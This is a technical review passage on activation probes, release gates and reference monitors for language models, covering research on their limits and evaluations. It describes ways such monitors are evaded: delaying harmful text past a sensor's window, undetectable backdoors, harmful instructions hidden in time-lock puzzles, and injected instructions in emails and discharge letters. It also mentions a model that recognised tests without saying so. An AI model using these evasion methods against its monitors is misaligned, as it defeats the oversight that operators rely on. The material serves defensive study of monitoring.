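An access matrix specifies exactly which decisions are correct. A probe's developer has only labelled examples, and the probe's score estimates how closely a new activation resembles the harmful ones. Many sets of weights can separate the same examples but will classify some other cases differently.

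In 1972, Anderson blamed much of the insecurity of computer systems on a similar gap, the lack of an abstract model of security. Without one, designers had no basis for deriving technical requirements, and evaluators had no criteria for accepting the finished system.

### Policies that a monitor can enforce

Schneider, in *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), worked out which policies a monitor can enforce by watching a program's steps and stopping it before a forbidden one. Such a monitor cannot predict the program's later steps or determine what the program would have done in other circumstances. Reference monitors and firewalls are monitors of this kind.

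Schneider proved that these monitors can enforce only safety properties, a technical term for policies of the form "nothing bad ever happens". A safety property meets two conditions:

- each run of the program either complies or not, regardless of what happens in other runs;
- every violation shows after a finite number of steps, and nothing the program does later can repair it.

A monitor can detect an access control violation from the run so far. If user B may not read the payroll file, the policy is broken as soon as B's program tries to read it. The monitor cannot determine from one run whether an output reveals a secret, because that depends on whether a different secret would have produced a different output. It also cannot establish from any finite run that a system has broken a promise that every user will eventually get the printer, because the printer may still become free however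 long a user has waited.

"The model gives no harmful help" could be a safety property if someone had a complete list of the texts that count as harmful help. Once an answer has explained a working way to break into a network, later text cannot undo the disclosure. The monitor would stop the model just before the released text matched an entry in the list.

Nobody has such a list, or a program that could replace it. *Enforceable Security Policies Revisited* (Basin, Jugé and colleagues, 2012) defines a policy as enforceable if some program can check each next step, always finish, and always give the right answer. Whether help is harmful may depend on facts outside the text. Instructions that are legitimate to give a security tester hired by the company are harmful to give a burglar. An operator can supply some of these facts, for example by verifying security staff and giving them a special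 permission. That part of the policy then becomes an ordinary access rule.

Other behaviours that developers want to detect are defined over several runs. For example, Oldfield and colleagues identified answers caused by a user's hint by comparing runs with and without the hint. A monitor that is given only the run with the hint can estimate from similar cases whether the hint caused the answer, but it cannot observe what the model would have written without it.

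Basin and colleagues also point out that not every safety property is enforceable, because a monitor can prevent some events but only observe others. For example, a monitor can enforce a rule that nobody may log in for three minutes after a failure, because it can block the login, but it cannot enforce a rule that every request must lead to a delivery within three minutes, because it cannot prevent time from passing.

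A language model's monitor cannot stop what users do on their own computers, so the developer cannot enforce the rule "Nobody uses the model's answers in an attack" and has to replace it with a rule about which text to release. That rule would have to cover every way of giving harmful help. Schneider describes the same difficulty with a much simpler rule, that a program may not send messages after reading a file. It works only if the rule's author has identified every way the program can send a message, including obscure ones.

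### Whether the model counts towards the monitor's size

A linear probe on a vector of 4,096 activations has 4,097 parameters, few enough for one person to check all of its arithmetic. The model that computes those activations may have 8 billion parameters, far more than the number of instructions in GCOS III, a system that Anderson's panel considered too large to analyse.

The argument for counting the model is that its layers alone can make the verdict wrong. In the earlier example, the engineer swapped two entries of the residual stream, and analyzing only the probe would have revealed nothing wrong.

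Anderson's reference monitor was supposed to work whatever the programs under it did, so nobody had to analyse those programs. *Proof-Carrying Certificates for LLM Pipelines* (Koomullil, 2026) takes this approach to language models. It uses the proof checker Lean to verify the ordinary computations around a model, and places the model itself outside the trust boundary.

Engineers can treat the model as untrusted input when they prove mediation correctness, but not when they try to prove policy effectiveness. A mediation claim such as "the gate releases an answer only if its score is at most 0.5" can hold for every possible activation, so its proof can ignore where the activation came from. Proving a policy claim such as "an answer that scores at most 0.5 is harmless" would require facts about how this model's layers turn text into activations, because a different model could produce the same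 activations for a harmful answer.

Size is becoming less of an obstacle to proving ordinary code correct. *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* (2026) explains that the main burden of large proofs has been writing them, and that language models can now do much of that work. A proof checker rejects wrong proofs, so nobody has to trust the model. This might eventually make it feasible to verify a release gate and much of a serving engine, but proving the monitor's verdict right would still require a definition of harmful help, which is missing.

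### Telling intent from topic

A monitor that enforces a policy exactly is both sound (it stops every run that breaks the policy) and transparent (it stops no run that complies). Soundness alone is easy to achieve. Schneider notes that a monitor may enforce a stricter policy than the intended one, and the strictest policy stops everything. Similarly, a probe with a low enough threshold would catch every attack. Its practical value therefore depends on how many legitimate requests it refuses when it catches nearly all the harmful ones.

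*The Entanglement Wall* (Schwarz, 2026) tested an activation sensor on three open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. The sensor compares a model's activations with 43 groups of stored examples, 24 of them dangerous and 19 harmless. For each token, it takes the highest cosine similarity to any dangerous example and subtracts the highest cosine similarity to any harmless one. It averages this difference over the opening of the answer, up to token 20, and blocks the answer if the average is above zero.

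A keyword classifier selected 480 harmful prompts from HarmBench and two similar collections as within the sensor's scope. The sensor blocked 95.5% to 97.7% of the attacks in which the model gave usable harmful help. It also blocked 59.6% to 68.4% of the harmless prompts in XSTest.

Schwarz studied the underlying geometry with a simpler probe, a single direction from the average activation for ordinary instructions to the average for harmful requests. The probe separated new examples of the two almost perfectly. But the harmful and harmless prompts came from different collections, so they also differed in topic and style, and the probe could have been detecting those differences rather than harmfulness.

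Schwarz therefore built 163 pairs of prompts that share a topic and a style of wording but aim at different outcomes. In an invented example, one prompt asks how to hide a tracking app on a partner's phone, and the other asks how to find one on your own phone. Schwarz then applied the probe to these pairs without retraining it.

| | Llama 3.1 8B | Mistral 7B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC, separate collections | 0.998 | 0.996 | 0.999 |
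| AUROC, 70 pairs that a guard model labelled correctly | 0.656 | 0.692 | 0.819 |
| AUROC, all 163 pairs | 0.590 | 0.605 | 0.690 |
| Pairs in which the harmful prompt scored higher | 66% | 72% | 85% |
| Harmless prompts passed when the probe catches 95% of harmful ones | 8.0% | 9.8% | 21.5% |

The last three rows cover all 163 pairs. In most pairs, the harmful prompt scored higher than the harmless one, so the direction carries some information about intent. But a monitor needs one threshold for all topics, and harmful and harmless scores overlapped too much across pairs. A harmless question about explosives might score higher than a harmful one about fraud. A threshold that caught 95% of the harmful prompts would have blocked 78% to 92% of the harmless ones.

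Training classifiers on the pairs raised the AUROC to between 0.89 and 0.93. When Schwarz held out a whole batch from training, the AUROC on that batch fell to between 0.66 and 0.78. At thresholds that caught 95% of the harmful prompts in the pairs, these classifiers also blocked 80% to 100% of XSTest. Classifiers that used only word and character frequencies also lost accuracy on held-out batches, which suggests that the trained classifiers had partly learned quirks in how each batch was written.

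Schwarz does not rule out reading intent from activations. Another version of the paper compares ten methods on a different set of 70 pairs, and some did much better. A probe that accounts for how activations normally vary had an AUROC of 0.95 to 0.97. With thresholds set on other data, this probe and a related one still blocked 9 to 18 of the 70 harmless prompts, and they caught fewer harmful prompts in other sets of pairs. All the prompts were synthetic, single-turn and in English, so the error rates on real traffic could be quite different.

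The drop from 0.99 to about 0.6 is therefore better evidence about one way of training probes than about activations in general. It matters for certification because the near-perfect score did not reveal the problem. Both collections were consistent with "detect harmful intent" and with "detect dangerous topics", and only prompts on which those rules disagree could show which one the probe had learned.

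### What a test can establish

Developers often hire people to attack a system before release. In 1972 these groups were called tiger teams, and Anderson thought their value questionable. The results depend on the team's skill and experience, and correcting the flaws it finds gives no assurance that it found them all. If a team fails to break in, the system's security is still unknown, though every team the panel knew of had succeeded.

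An unsuccessful attack may not show whether a sensor works. In one of Schwarz's experiments, an instruction to begin with a neutral 30-word introduction cut the share of answers that the sensor blocked from 100% to 5%. The attack failed because none of the answers contained usable harmful help, but this is no evidence that the sensor would have stopped a successful attack that delayed the harmful part.

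Random testing supports a more exact conclusion. Suppose a monitor fails on a share p of all cases, and a tester draws n cases independently. The chance of seeing no failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives the largest failure rate that is still compatible with a clean test at 95% confidence:

n · ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3, so p ≈ 3/n when p is small.

If a probe catches all of 300 randomly drawn attacks, the tester can conclude that it misses at most about 1% of such attacks. Showing that it misses no more than one in a million would take about three million attacks without a miss. These limits assume independent cases, so repeating similar prompts does not help much. LMSM executed 37,488 requests without a mix-up. If those runs were independent, the failure rate would be at most about one in 12,500, but they reused the same 852 prompts.

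The bound also applies only to cases like those in the test. Attackers search for prompts that the monitor misses, rather than drawing them at random from a developer's collection. A monitor that fails on one prompt in a million might do very well in any test of practical size, and an automated search might still find a prompt that it misses. The rule is more useful for false alarms, since most legitimate users are not trying to trigger them, though the false alarm rate still depends on the mix of requests.

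Schwarz writes that Kramár and colleagues reported that a Gemini probe had false-positive rates of 0.7% on general traffic and 6.71% on hard negatives, harmless prompts that are hard to tell from harmful ones. If a tenth of a service's requests were hard negatives, its overall false-positive rate would be about 1.3%, nearly twice the rate for general traffic.

### When almost every request is harmless

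Such rates produce many false alarms. If 100 of a million requests are harmful, as in the earlier example, a monitor that detects 95% of them and flags 2.2% of the harmless ones raises 95 true alarms and about 22,000 false ones, so about one alarm in 233 is real.

Improving detection would barely change this ratio, because perfect detection would add only five true alarms. For half of the alarms to be real, the false-positive rate would have to fall to about 0.0095%. By the rule of three, which puts the upper bound at 3/n, a developer would need to test nearly 32,000 randomly drawn harmless requests without a false alarm to show that the rate was that low. XSTest has 250 harmless prompts, so zero false alarms on it would show only that the rate for prompts of that kind is at most about 1.2%.

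### What verifiers can prove about a neural network

Formal verification can cover more inputs than any test. A verifier takes a network, a set of inputs and a condition on the output. It either proves that the output meets the condition for every input in the set, finds an input for which it doesn't, or runs out of time.

For a linear probe, the calculation fits on one line. The earlier activation (2, −1, 0.5) had a score of 1.0 with the weights (1.5, 0.5, −2). If no entry changes by more than 0.1, the score changes by at most

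0.1 × (1.5 + 0.5 + 2) = 0.4

The score is therefore at least 0.6 everywhere in that box. The sigmoid turns 0.6 into about 0.65, which is above the threshold of 0.5, so the monitor flags every activation in the box. Testing could not show this, because the box contains infinitely many activations.

The hard part is connecting the box to language. A proof that the monitor flags every rewording of a harmful request must define the rewordings and show that the model maps all of them into the box. The second step requires bounding the output of every layer up to the probe.

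*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports what current verification tools can do. The largest network was an image classifier with 138 million parameters, and some of its tasks allowed changes to only a single pixel. One benchmark tested two vision transformers, which use attention as language models do. They had 68,000 to 76,000 parameters, and to make them easier to verify, the benchmark's designers had reduced the number of layers and attention heads and replaced the usual normalisation step. A language model with 8 billion parameters is more than 100,000 times larger than either of these.

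The competition's one text benchmark, safeNLP, has much the same structure as an activation monitor. A language model turns each sentence into a vector, and a classifier with about 4,000 parameters takes 30 numbers as input and sorts the sentence into one of two classes. One of the datasets covers users asking whether they are talking to a machine. For each question, the benchmark's designers generated rewordings and drew the smallest box containing all their vectors. The verifier had to prove that the classifier recognises every point in the box as such a question.

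A successful proof covers the classifier but not the language model that produces its input vectors. Another rewording of the same question may produce a vector outside the box, where the proof does not apply. A sentence with a different meaning may also produce a vector inside the box. A larger box would cover more rewordings but also risk including sentences that belong in the other class.

Verifiers can return wrong results, so they belong to the trusted computing base. The winning tool had one result that was wrong or lacked a valid counterexample, and the fourth-place tool had 94. Ladner and colleagues hope to eventually require the tools to produce proofs along with their verdicts. Many verifiers also assume exact real arithmetic, but computers round, so the result on a real machine can differ for an input very close to a threshold.

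Researchers are looking for ways around the problem of size. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) draws on the theory of simpler computing devices whose abilities mathematicians already understand, but still presents formal guarantees for language models as something the field needs. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) aims for a weaker guarantee, a rigorous bound on the probability of rare unsafe behaviour. According to the paper, earlier methods for language models gave only estimates with no guarantee of accuracy. Such a bound still requires a definition of the unsafe event, and if that definition relies on a fallible classifier, the classifier's errors carry over to the bound.

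### Models built to defeat inspection

An operator may also get its model or monitor from a supplier it does not trust, and hope to find any hidden behaviour by examining the weights. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) proves that this cannot work for one class of networks.

The first layer of these networks is a matrix A of random numbers that compresses a long input into a shorter vector and stays fixed during training. A dishonest trainer picks a secret list of whole numbers z and generates A so that Az is almost zero. For any input x, the network then gives almost the same output for x and x + z, even if the two look very different. For example, if A is (1.50, 0.52, −2.01) and z is (1, 1, 1), then Az is 0.01.

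If we treat A as a linear monitor, z lies almost inside its blind subspace. Anyone can compute that subspace, but the network accepts only whole numbers within a limited range, such as pixel values, so producing these pairs of inputs requires a suitable whole-number vector close to the subspace. Finding one is easy when the vector has three entries. With enough entries it is infeasible under standard cryptographic assumptions, so only the trainer can produce the pairs.

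Honestly generated matrices also have such vectors, although nobody knows them, so their existence isn't evidence of tampering. Bogdanov and colleagues prove that when the compression is strong enough, the weights of honest and dishonest networks follow almost the same probability distribution. Even an inspector with unlimited computing power could then do little better than guess whether a network was honest. If a monitor were built this way, its supplier could use z to give a harmful input almost the same score as a harmless one.

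The proof does not extend to ordinary language models, which do not begin with such a frozen random matrix. It also requires that the later layers neither magnify nor shrink differences too much. Other researchers have constructed undetectable backdoors for certain language models, but Bogdanov and colleagues describe that method as far from practical, and it requires even honest models to contain deliberately scrambled programs. An operator could plausibly defend against Bogdanov and colleagues' own backdoor by insisting on generating A itself, since the trainer departs from honest training only in how it generates A.

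Cryptography also limits what a monitor outside the model can detect. In *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) use time-lock puzzles, which are quick to create but take a set amount of computation to open. An attacker puts a harmful instruction in a puzzle and hides the puzzle in an innocent-looking prompt. The model in their proof has time to open the puzzle and follows the instruction. A filter that runs much faster than the model cannot tell the prompt from a harmless one, however well it is trained. Ball and colleagues accept that this model is contrived, but their proof rules out any method for building a fast and reliable prompt filter for every model.

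The theorem assumes that the filter has no access to the model's internal computation, so it does not directly cover activation monitors. A probe does little computation itself, but it reads the results of the model's computation and might detect the instruction once the model has solved the puzzle. This would require the recovered instruction to appear at the layer and in the directions that the probe reads, before the gate releases the answer. Ball and colleagues do not prove that it would.

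## Activation signals as evidence for a separate gate

Nobody can yet prove that a probe's output is correct, but an operator does not have to rely on the probe alone. A conventional program with fixed rules can sit between the model and the outside world and make the final decision, using the probe's score as one input. The fixed rules still apply when the probe is wrong.

### A gate in front of an agent's tools

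An AI agent reads files, sends emails or transfers money by writing tool calls, which are requests that other software carries out. *Causality Laundering* (Chinaei, 2026) describes the Agentic Reference Monitor (ARM), a separate program that receives every tool call and either forwards or refuses it.

Each call goes through four layers of rules, none of which uses a language model, and a refusal by any layer is final. The first layer sets fixed limits, such as blocking access to files that normally hold passwords or keys and rejecting any argument of more than 10,000 characters. The second traces where the call's data came from. The third derives limits from the tool's input format, such as allowing only 100 characters in a field named "note". The fourth applies the operator's permissions for the session, much like a row of Anderson's access matrix.

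To trace data, ARM ranks data sources from most to least trusted: the operator's instructions, the user's messages, trusted tools, untrusted tools, and the descriptions that tool servers give of their own tools. A tool call gets the lowest rank of any data in its history. Suppose an agent reads a stranger's email asking for a $50,000 transfer, has a formatting tool rewrite it, and tries to send the result to the finance department. The formatting tool is harmless, but ARM blocks the call because the text still comes from the stranger's email.

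ARM also tracks its own refusals, because a refusal can leak information. An agent that isn't allowed to read a password file can still learn from the refusal that the file exists, and email that fact to an attacker. ARM therefore links each refusal to the next tool call and refuses that call too. Chinaei accepts that this will block some harmless calls and miss slower leaks. Read literally, the published algorithm would make each refusal trigger another without end, but the remark about slower leaks suggests that the prototype is less strict.

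ARM stopped all three attacks in a test, while a simpler version that only checked whether a value had appeared earlier in the session stopped none. Each decision took less than a millisecond. Chinaei had designed each attack to isolate one of ARM's features and did not measure how often ARM blocks legitimate work.

### ARM and the three requirements

Chinaei argues that ARM meets all of Anderson's requirements. Each argument depends on conditions outside ARM's own code:

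| Requirement | Chinaei's argument | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Complete mediation | ARM is the only connection between the agent and its tools | The operator routes every tool through ARM |
| Tamper resistance | ARM runs in its own process, so the agent cannot change its rules, permissions or records | The operating system keeps the processes apart, and no tool can write to ARM's files |
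| Verifiability | Each layer follows fixed rules that engineers can analyse and test separately | The Python runtime, the graph library and the trust labels are also correct |

Chinaei describes the routing of every call through ARM as an operational assumption, which code alone cannot guarantee. For example, if an agent is allowed to run its own programs, ARM checks the call that starts a program, but the program might then open a network connection without going through ARM. To prevent this, the operator would have to confine such programs to a sandbox that can be left only through ARM. GCOS III had a similar weakness, since its services could do things for a program that the program was not allowed to do directly.

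ARM's log gives some protection against later tampering. Each entry includes a hash of the one before it, so changing an old entry breaks the chain. Someone who controlled ARM could still recompute the whole chain without detection, unless the operator kept a copy of the latest hash elsewhere.

The case for ARM is strongest on verifiability. Chinaei counts about 910 lines of Python, although the component sizes in the paper add up to more than 1,100. Either figure is far below the 200,000 or more instructions in GCOS III. A linear probe is smaller still, but its verdict depends on the model. ARM's rules depend instead on whoever connects a tool and decides which of its outputs to trust. If that person labels a stranger's email address as trusted, ARM will consistently apply the wrong label.

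### What a gate on tools cannot judge

A user who asks a chatbot how to break into a company's network can do harm with the answer alone. The model makes no tool call, so ARM has nothing to check.

Tool calls can also be harmful without breaking any of ARM's rules. ARM defends against outsiders who plant instructions in emails, web pages and other material the agent reads. Chinaei leaves malicious users out of scope, although Anderson's panel started from that adversary. If a user asks an agent to write a phishing email and send it to an address the operator permits, the call could pass every layer. A message that uses no tool output gets the highest rank, because ARM finds no untrusted data in its history.

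To stop such a message, a gate needs some estimate of what the text means or what the model is doing, and a probe can supply one.

### How much a probe's evidence adds

The release gate in LMSM has no knowledge of harm either. It applies fixed rules to the scores it receives, and the probes do the detecting. Zhang and colleagues measured how much the probes reduced harmful output from Qwen3-4B, which already refuses many harmful requests by itself. They compared the model without enforcement to the checkpoint policy, which decides once after 64 tokens, and the anytime policy, which checks after every token:

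| Test | No enforcement | Checkpoint | Anytime |
|---|---|---|---|
| Successful attacks, HarmBench (602 prompts) | 39.4% | 3.3% | 5.5% |
| Successful attacks, StrongREJECT (313 prompts) | 6.6% | 1.4% | 2.3% |
| Successful attacks, WildJailbreak (2,000 prompts) | 43.2% | 6.7% | 6.3% |
| False refusals, XSTest (250 harmless prompts) | 0.8% | 3.1% | 5.2% |

The probes were trained on a separate part of WildJailbreak, so their success on that collection is the least surprising. None of their training data came from HarmBench. On 224 HarmBench prompts about behaviours that did not appear during development, the checkpoint policy reduced the attack success rate from 36.2% to 2.2%.

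The size of the effect depends on which classifier judges the answers. The attack figures in the table come from Llama Guard 3, a guard model from Meta. HarmBench's own classifier rated 50.1% of answers harmful without enforcement and 8.4% with the checkpoint policy. The policy therefore cut harmful answers by about 83% under HarmBench's classifier, compared with 92% under Llama Guard 3.

The false refusals are far fewer than for Schwarz's sensor, which blocked 60% to 68% of XSTest, so a probe can catch most attacks without refusing most alarming-sounding questions. Zhang and colleagues trained a separate probe for each of 15 kinds of harm, which may have helped. They did not use matched pairs like Schwarz's, which would show more directly whether the probes respond to intent or to topic.

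The checkpoint policy intervened on 2.2% of 3,042 ordinary requests. Almost all of these interventions were on open-ended requests, and none were on school mathematics or programming tasks. If few of a service's users were attackers, most of its refusals would still be of harmless requests.

All these prompts come from standard benchmarks, and none target the probes. Zhang and colleagues leave out attackers who search for wordings that lower a particular probe's score, so the 3.3% is not an estimate of how often such attackers would succeed.

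### Adding a guard model

A guard model reads text instead of activations, so it might catch attacks that a probe misses. Zhang and colleagues compared the checkpoint policy with a filter that runs Llama Guard 3 on finished answers, and then combined the two. They used a second guard model, WildGuard, to evaluate the results because Llama Guard could not fairly evaluate its own filtering. WildGuard rated 1.7% of the checkpoint policy's HarmBench releases as harmful, instead of 3.3%.

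| Defence | Harmful releases, HarmBench | Harmful releases, WildJailbreak | False refusals, XSTest | Added time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 filter | 3.3% | 8.9% | 1.1% | 9.6% |
| Checkpoint policy | 1.7% | 4.6% | 3.1% | 3.7% |
| Both | 0.5% | 1.9% | 3.3% | 10.2% |

The probes let through about half as much harmful text as the filter, but wrongly refused nearly three times as many harmless prompts. Running both took little longer than running the filter alone, because when the probes stopped an answer, the filter had to process only a short fixed refusal.

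The filter and the probes seem to miss some of the same harmful answers. Suppose WildGuard would rate the unprotected model about as harmful as the other judges did, at 39% to 50% on HarmBench. The filter alone then misses less than a tenth of the harmful answers, but it misses about 30% of those that get past the probes. Multiplying the two miss rates, as if the errors were independent, would therefore overstate the protection.

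An operator could also connect a probe to a gate that controls tool calls. Zhang and colleagues suggest a probe that detects when a model has drifted from its user's task after reading planted instructions, so that LMSM can stop the response before it reaches a tool. LMSM's rules can deny permission but never grant it. If ARM's fixed rules also checked every call that the probe let through, an attacker who drove the probe's score to zero still could not read the password file.

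### Rules that an auditor can read

A score of 0.73 for "cyberattack" says little about why a gate refused an answer. Rozenfeld, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2026), in *GAVEL*, build their rules from 23 simpler concepts, such as "threaten", "taxation" and "payment tools". Their rule for tax scams is

threaten AND taxation

and their rule for phishing is

create content AND (click or enter OR provide or give OR personal information).

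To teach a detector one of these concepts, the researchers collect about 300 short texts that express it. They ask the model to think about the concept while revising each text, and record the output of the attention step at several layers. They train a small network on these recordings to estimate the probability of each concept as the model writes. Once a concept's probability passes its threshold, the system treats the concept as present, normally for the rest of the conversation. When the concepts present satisfy a rule, the system can stop the model or replace its answer.

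This lets people who know nothing about activations criticise the policy. The rule for election propaganda is "create content AND electoral politics", and any reader can object that this also describes a neutral summary of party programmes. A reader can also work out that a threat in a short story, followed later by a question about tax, might satisfy the tax-scam rule. A slip in the paper is easy to find too. A second version of the phishing rule, in a more readable notation, has "grant" where the formula has the code for "provide or give". Such a mistake would be almost impossible to spot in a list of 4,096 weights.

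When a rule fires, an auditor can see which concepts were present and which words triggered them. The operator can change the rule without retraining the detector if the new rule uses existing concepts.

As with GateWatch's rules, the inputs are estimates, and a concept's name may not describe what its detector responds to. For example, when LMSM's rules over sparse-autoencoder features were tested on Gemma-3-4B, the rule for illegal activity fired on 33% of HarmBench prompts about illegal activity and on 37% of those about chemical and biological harm. The other seven category rules fired most often on their own category. An auditor has to measure how a rule behaves, as well as read it, to find such a mismatch.

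LMSM stores the rule, evidence, threshold and policy version for each refusal. Zhang and colleagues could also use one run without enforcement to calculate what any selection of the feature rules would have released. An auditor could use this method to check whether a rule's benefits justify its false refusals before the operator switches it on.

Rozenfeld and colleagues tested GAVEL on nine kinds of misuse with Mistral-7B. Its average AUROC was 0.99, and for each kind of misuse it flagged at most 2% of harmless conversations on related subjects. A classifier trained on whole categories of misuse, instead of the simpler concepts GAVEL uses, flagged 7% of these harmless conversations on average and 35% of those related to phishing. But GPT-4.1 wrote both the training texts and the test conversations, which may have made the task easier. On two outside collections of ordinary conversations,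 GAVEL flagged 0.8% of one and 8.8% of the other, and the second rate would be far too high for a public chatbot.

Reading activations helped when a model's purpose was hard to see in its text. In conversations where a model slipped self-promotion into medical advice, GAVEL detected 73% of cases, while GPT-4 detected 24% by reading the text. Rozenfeld and colleagues leave for future work attacks that aim to cause harm without triggering the concepts GAVEL monitors. They expect such attacks to be difficult because, for example, a scam that relies on threats can hardly work without making them.

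### Google's probes in Gemini

The probes Google DeepMind runs in Gemini target cyber misuse. Kramár and colleagues ran the underlying experiments on Gemini 2.5 Flash and monitored users' prompts, not the model's answers. They chose cyberattacks partly because harmful requests closely resemble valuable requests from people defending their systems and somewhat resemble everyday programming questions.

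Their paper recommends a cascade, in which a probe handles the clear cases and passes the uncertain ones to a language model. With thresholds of 0.2 and 0.9, for example, the cascade would accept a prompt that scores 0.12, flag one that scores 0.95, and send one that scores 0.73 to the language model. In one comparison, a cascade made fewer errors than Gemini 2.5 Flash alone with about a fiftieth of the computation, though the error bars were wide.

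A cascade saves computation because the probe alone approves any prompt that scores below the lower threshold, without running the language model. LMSM's gate with a Llama Guard filter, by contrast, checks every released answer twice. An attacker who can push the probe's score low enough therefore gets past both detectors in a cascade. Kramár and colleagues acknowledge that their techniques do not significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapt to the defence.

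An operator could limit this risk by sending a random sample of low-scoring prompts to the language model as well. This might reveal a wording that many attackers had begun to use, but it would not reliably stop any particular attack.

### Anthropic's probes and translated activations

Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers++*, which the company tried on live traffic, also uses a probe to decide which cases need a closer look. *AI Safety at the Frontier: Paper Highlights of January 2026* (2026) compares it with Google's research. Anthropic's probe reads all layers, while Google's reads a single middle layer. Anthropic's covers both prompts and answers and targets help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Both systems look for misuse by people, and neither deals with a model that learns during training to evade its probe.

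Anthropic has since turned to monitors for the model's own unwanted behaviour. It now runs production monitors built on tools that translate activations into text, but Lindsey says these tools are not yet reliable enough to be the main defence.

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes one such tool, which is built from two copies of the model. One learns to describe an activation in words, and the other learns to rebuild the activation from that description. Training rewards accurate reconstruction, so the description has to carry information about the activation, but nothing explicitly rewards it for being true. Each description also requires a language model to write text, whereas a linear probe needs only a weighted sum.

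The descriptions can still be revealing. Before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, auditors used them to find cases in which the model had recognised a test without saying so. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues confirmed their findings with other methods. Such checks are easier in an audit than in a monitor that has to decide before an answer goes out.

Such a monitor can perform unevenly. In *What the model knows but does not say*, Hauke, Clusmann and colleagues (2026) hid instructions in hospital discharge letters and gave the letters to Gemma-3-27B. A second language model, acting as a judge, checked the translated activations and the answers separately for signs of manipulation. When the hidden text set a reassuring tone that made Gemma leave out the patient's illnesses, the judge flagged 49 of 50 cases from the activations and 2 from the answers. With unaltered letters, it flagged at most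 2 of 50 from either source.

Another attack used the special markers that structure a model's input, and it made the model recommend a particular drug in all 50 cases. The judge flagged 7 of them from the activations and none from the answers. On a second model, Llama-3.3-70B, the judge flagged 6 of 50 from the activations, the same number as for unaltered letters.

A gate on the Gemma model that refused whatever the judge flagged from either source would have stopped 7 of the 50 drug recommendations instead of none, but it would also have raised a few false alarms. If it had skipped every other check whenever the translation was clean, it would have released the other 43.
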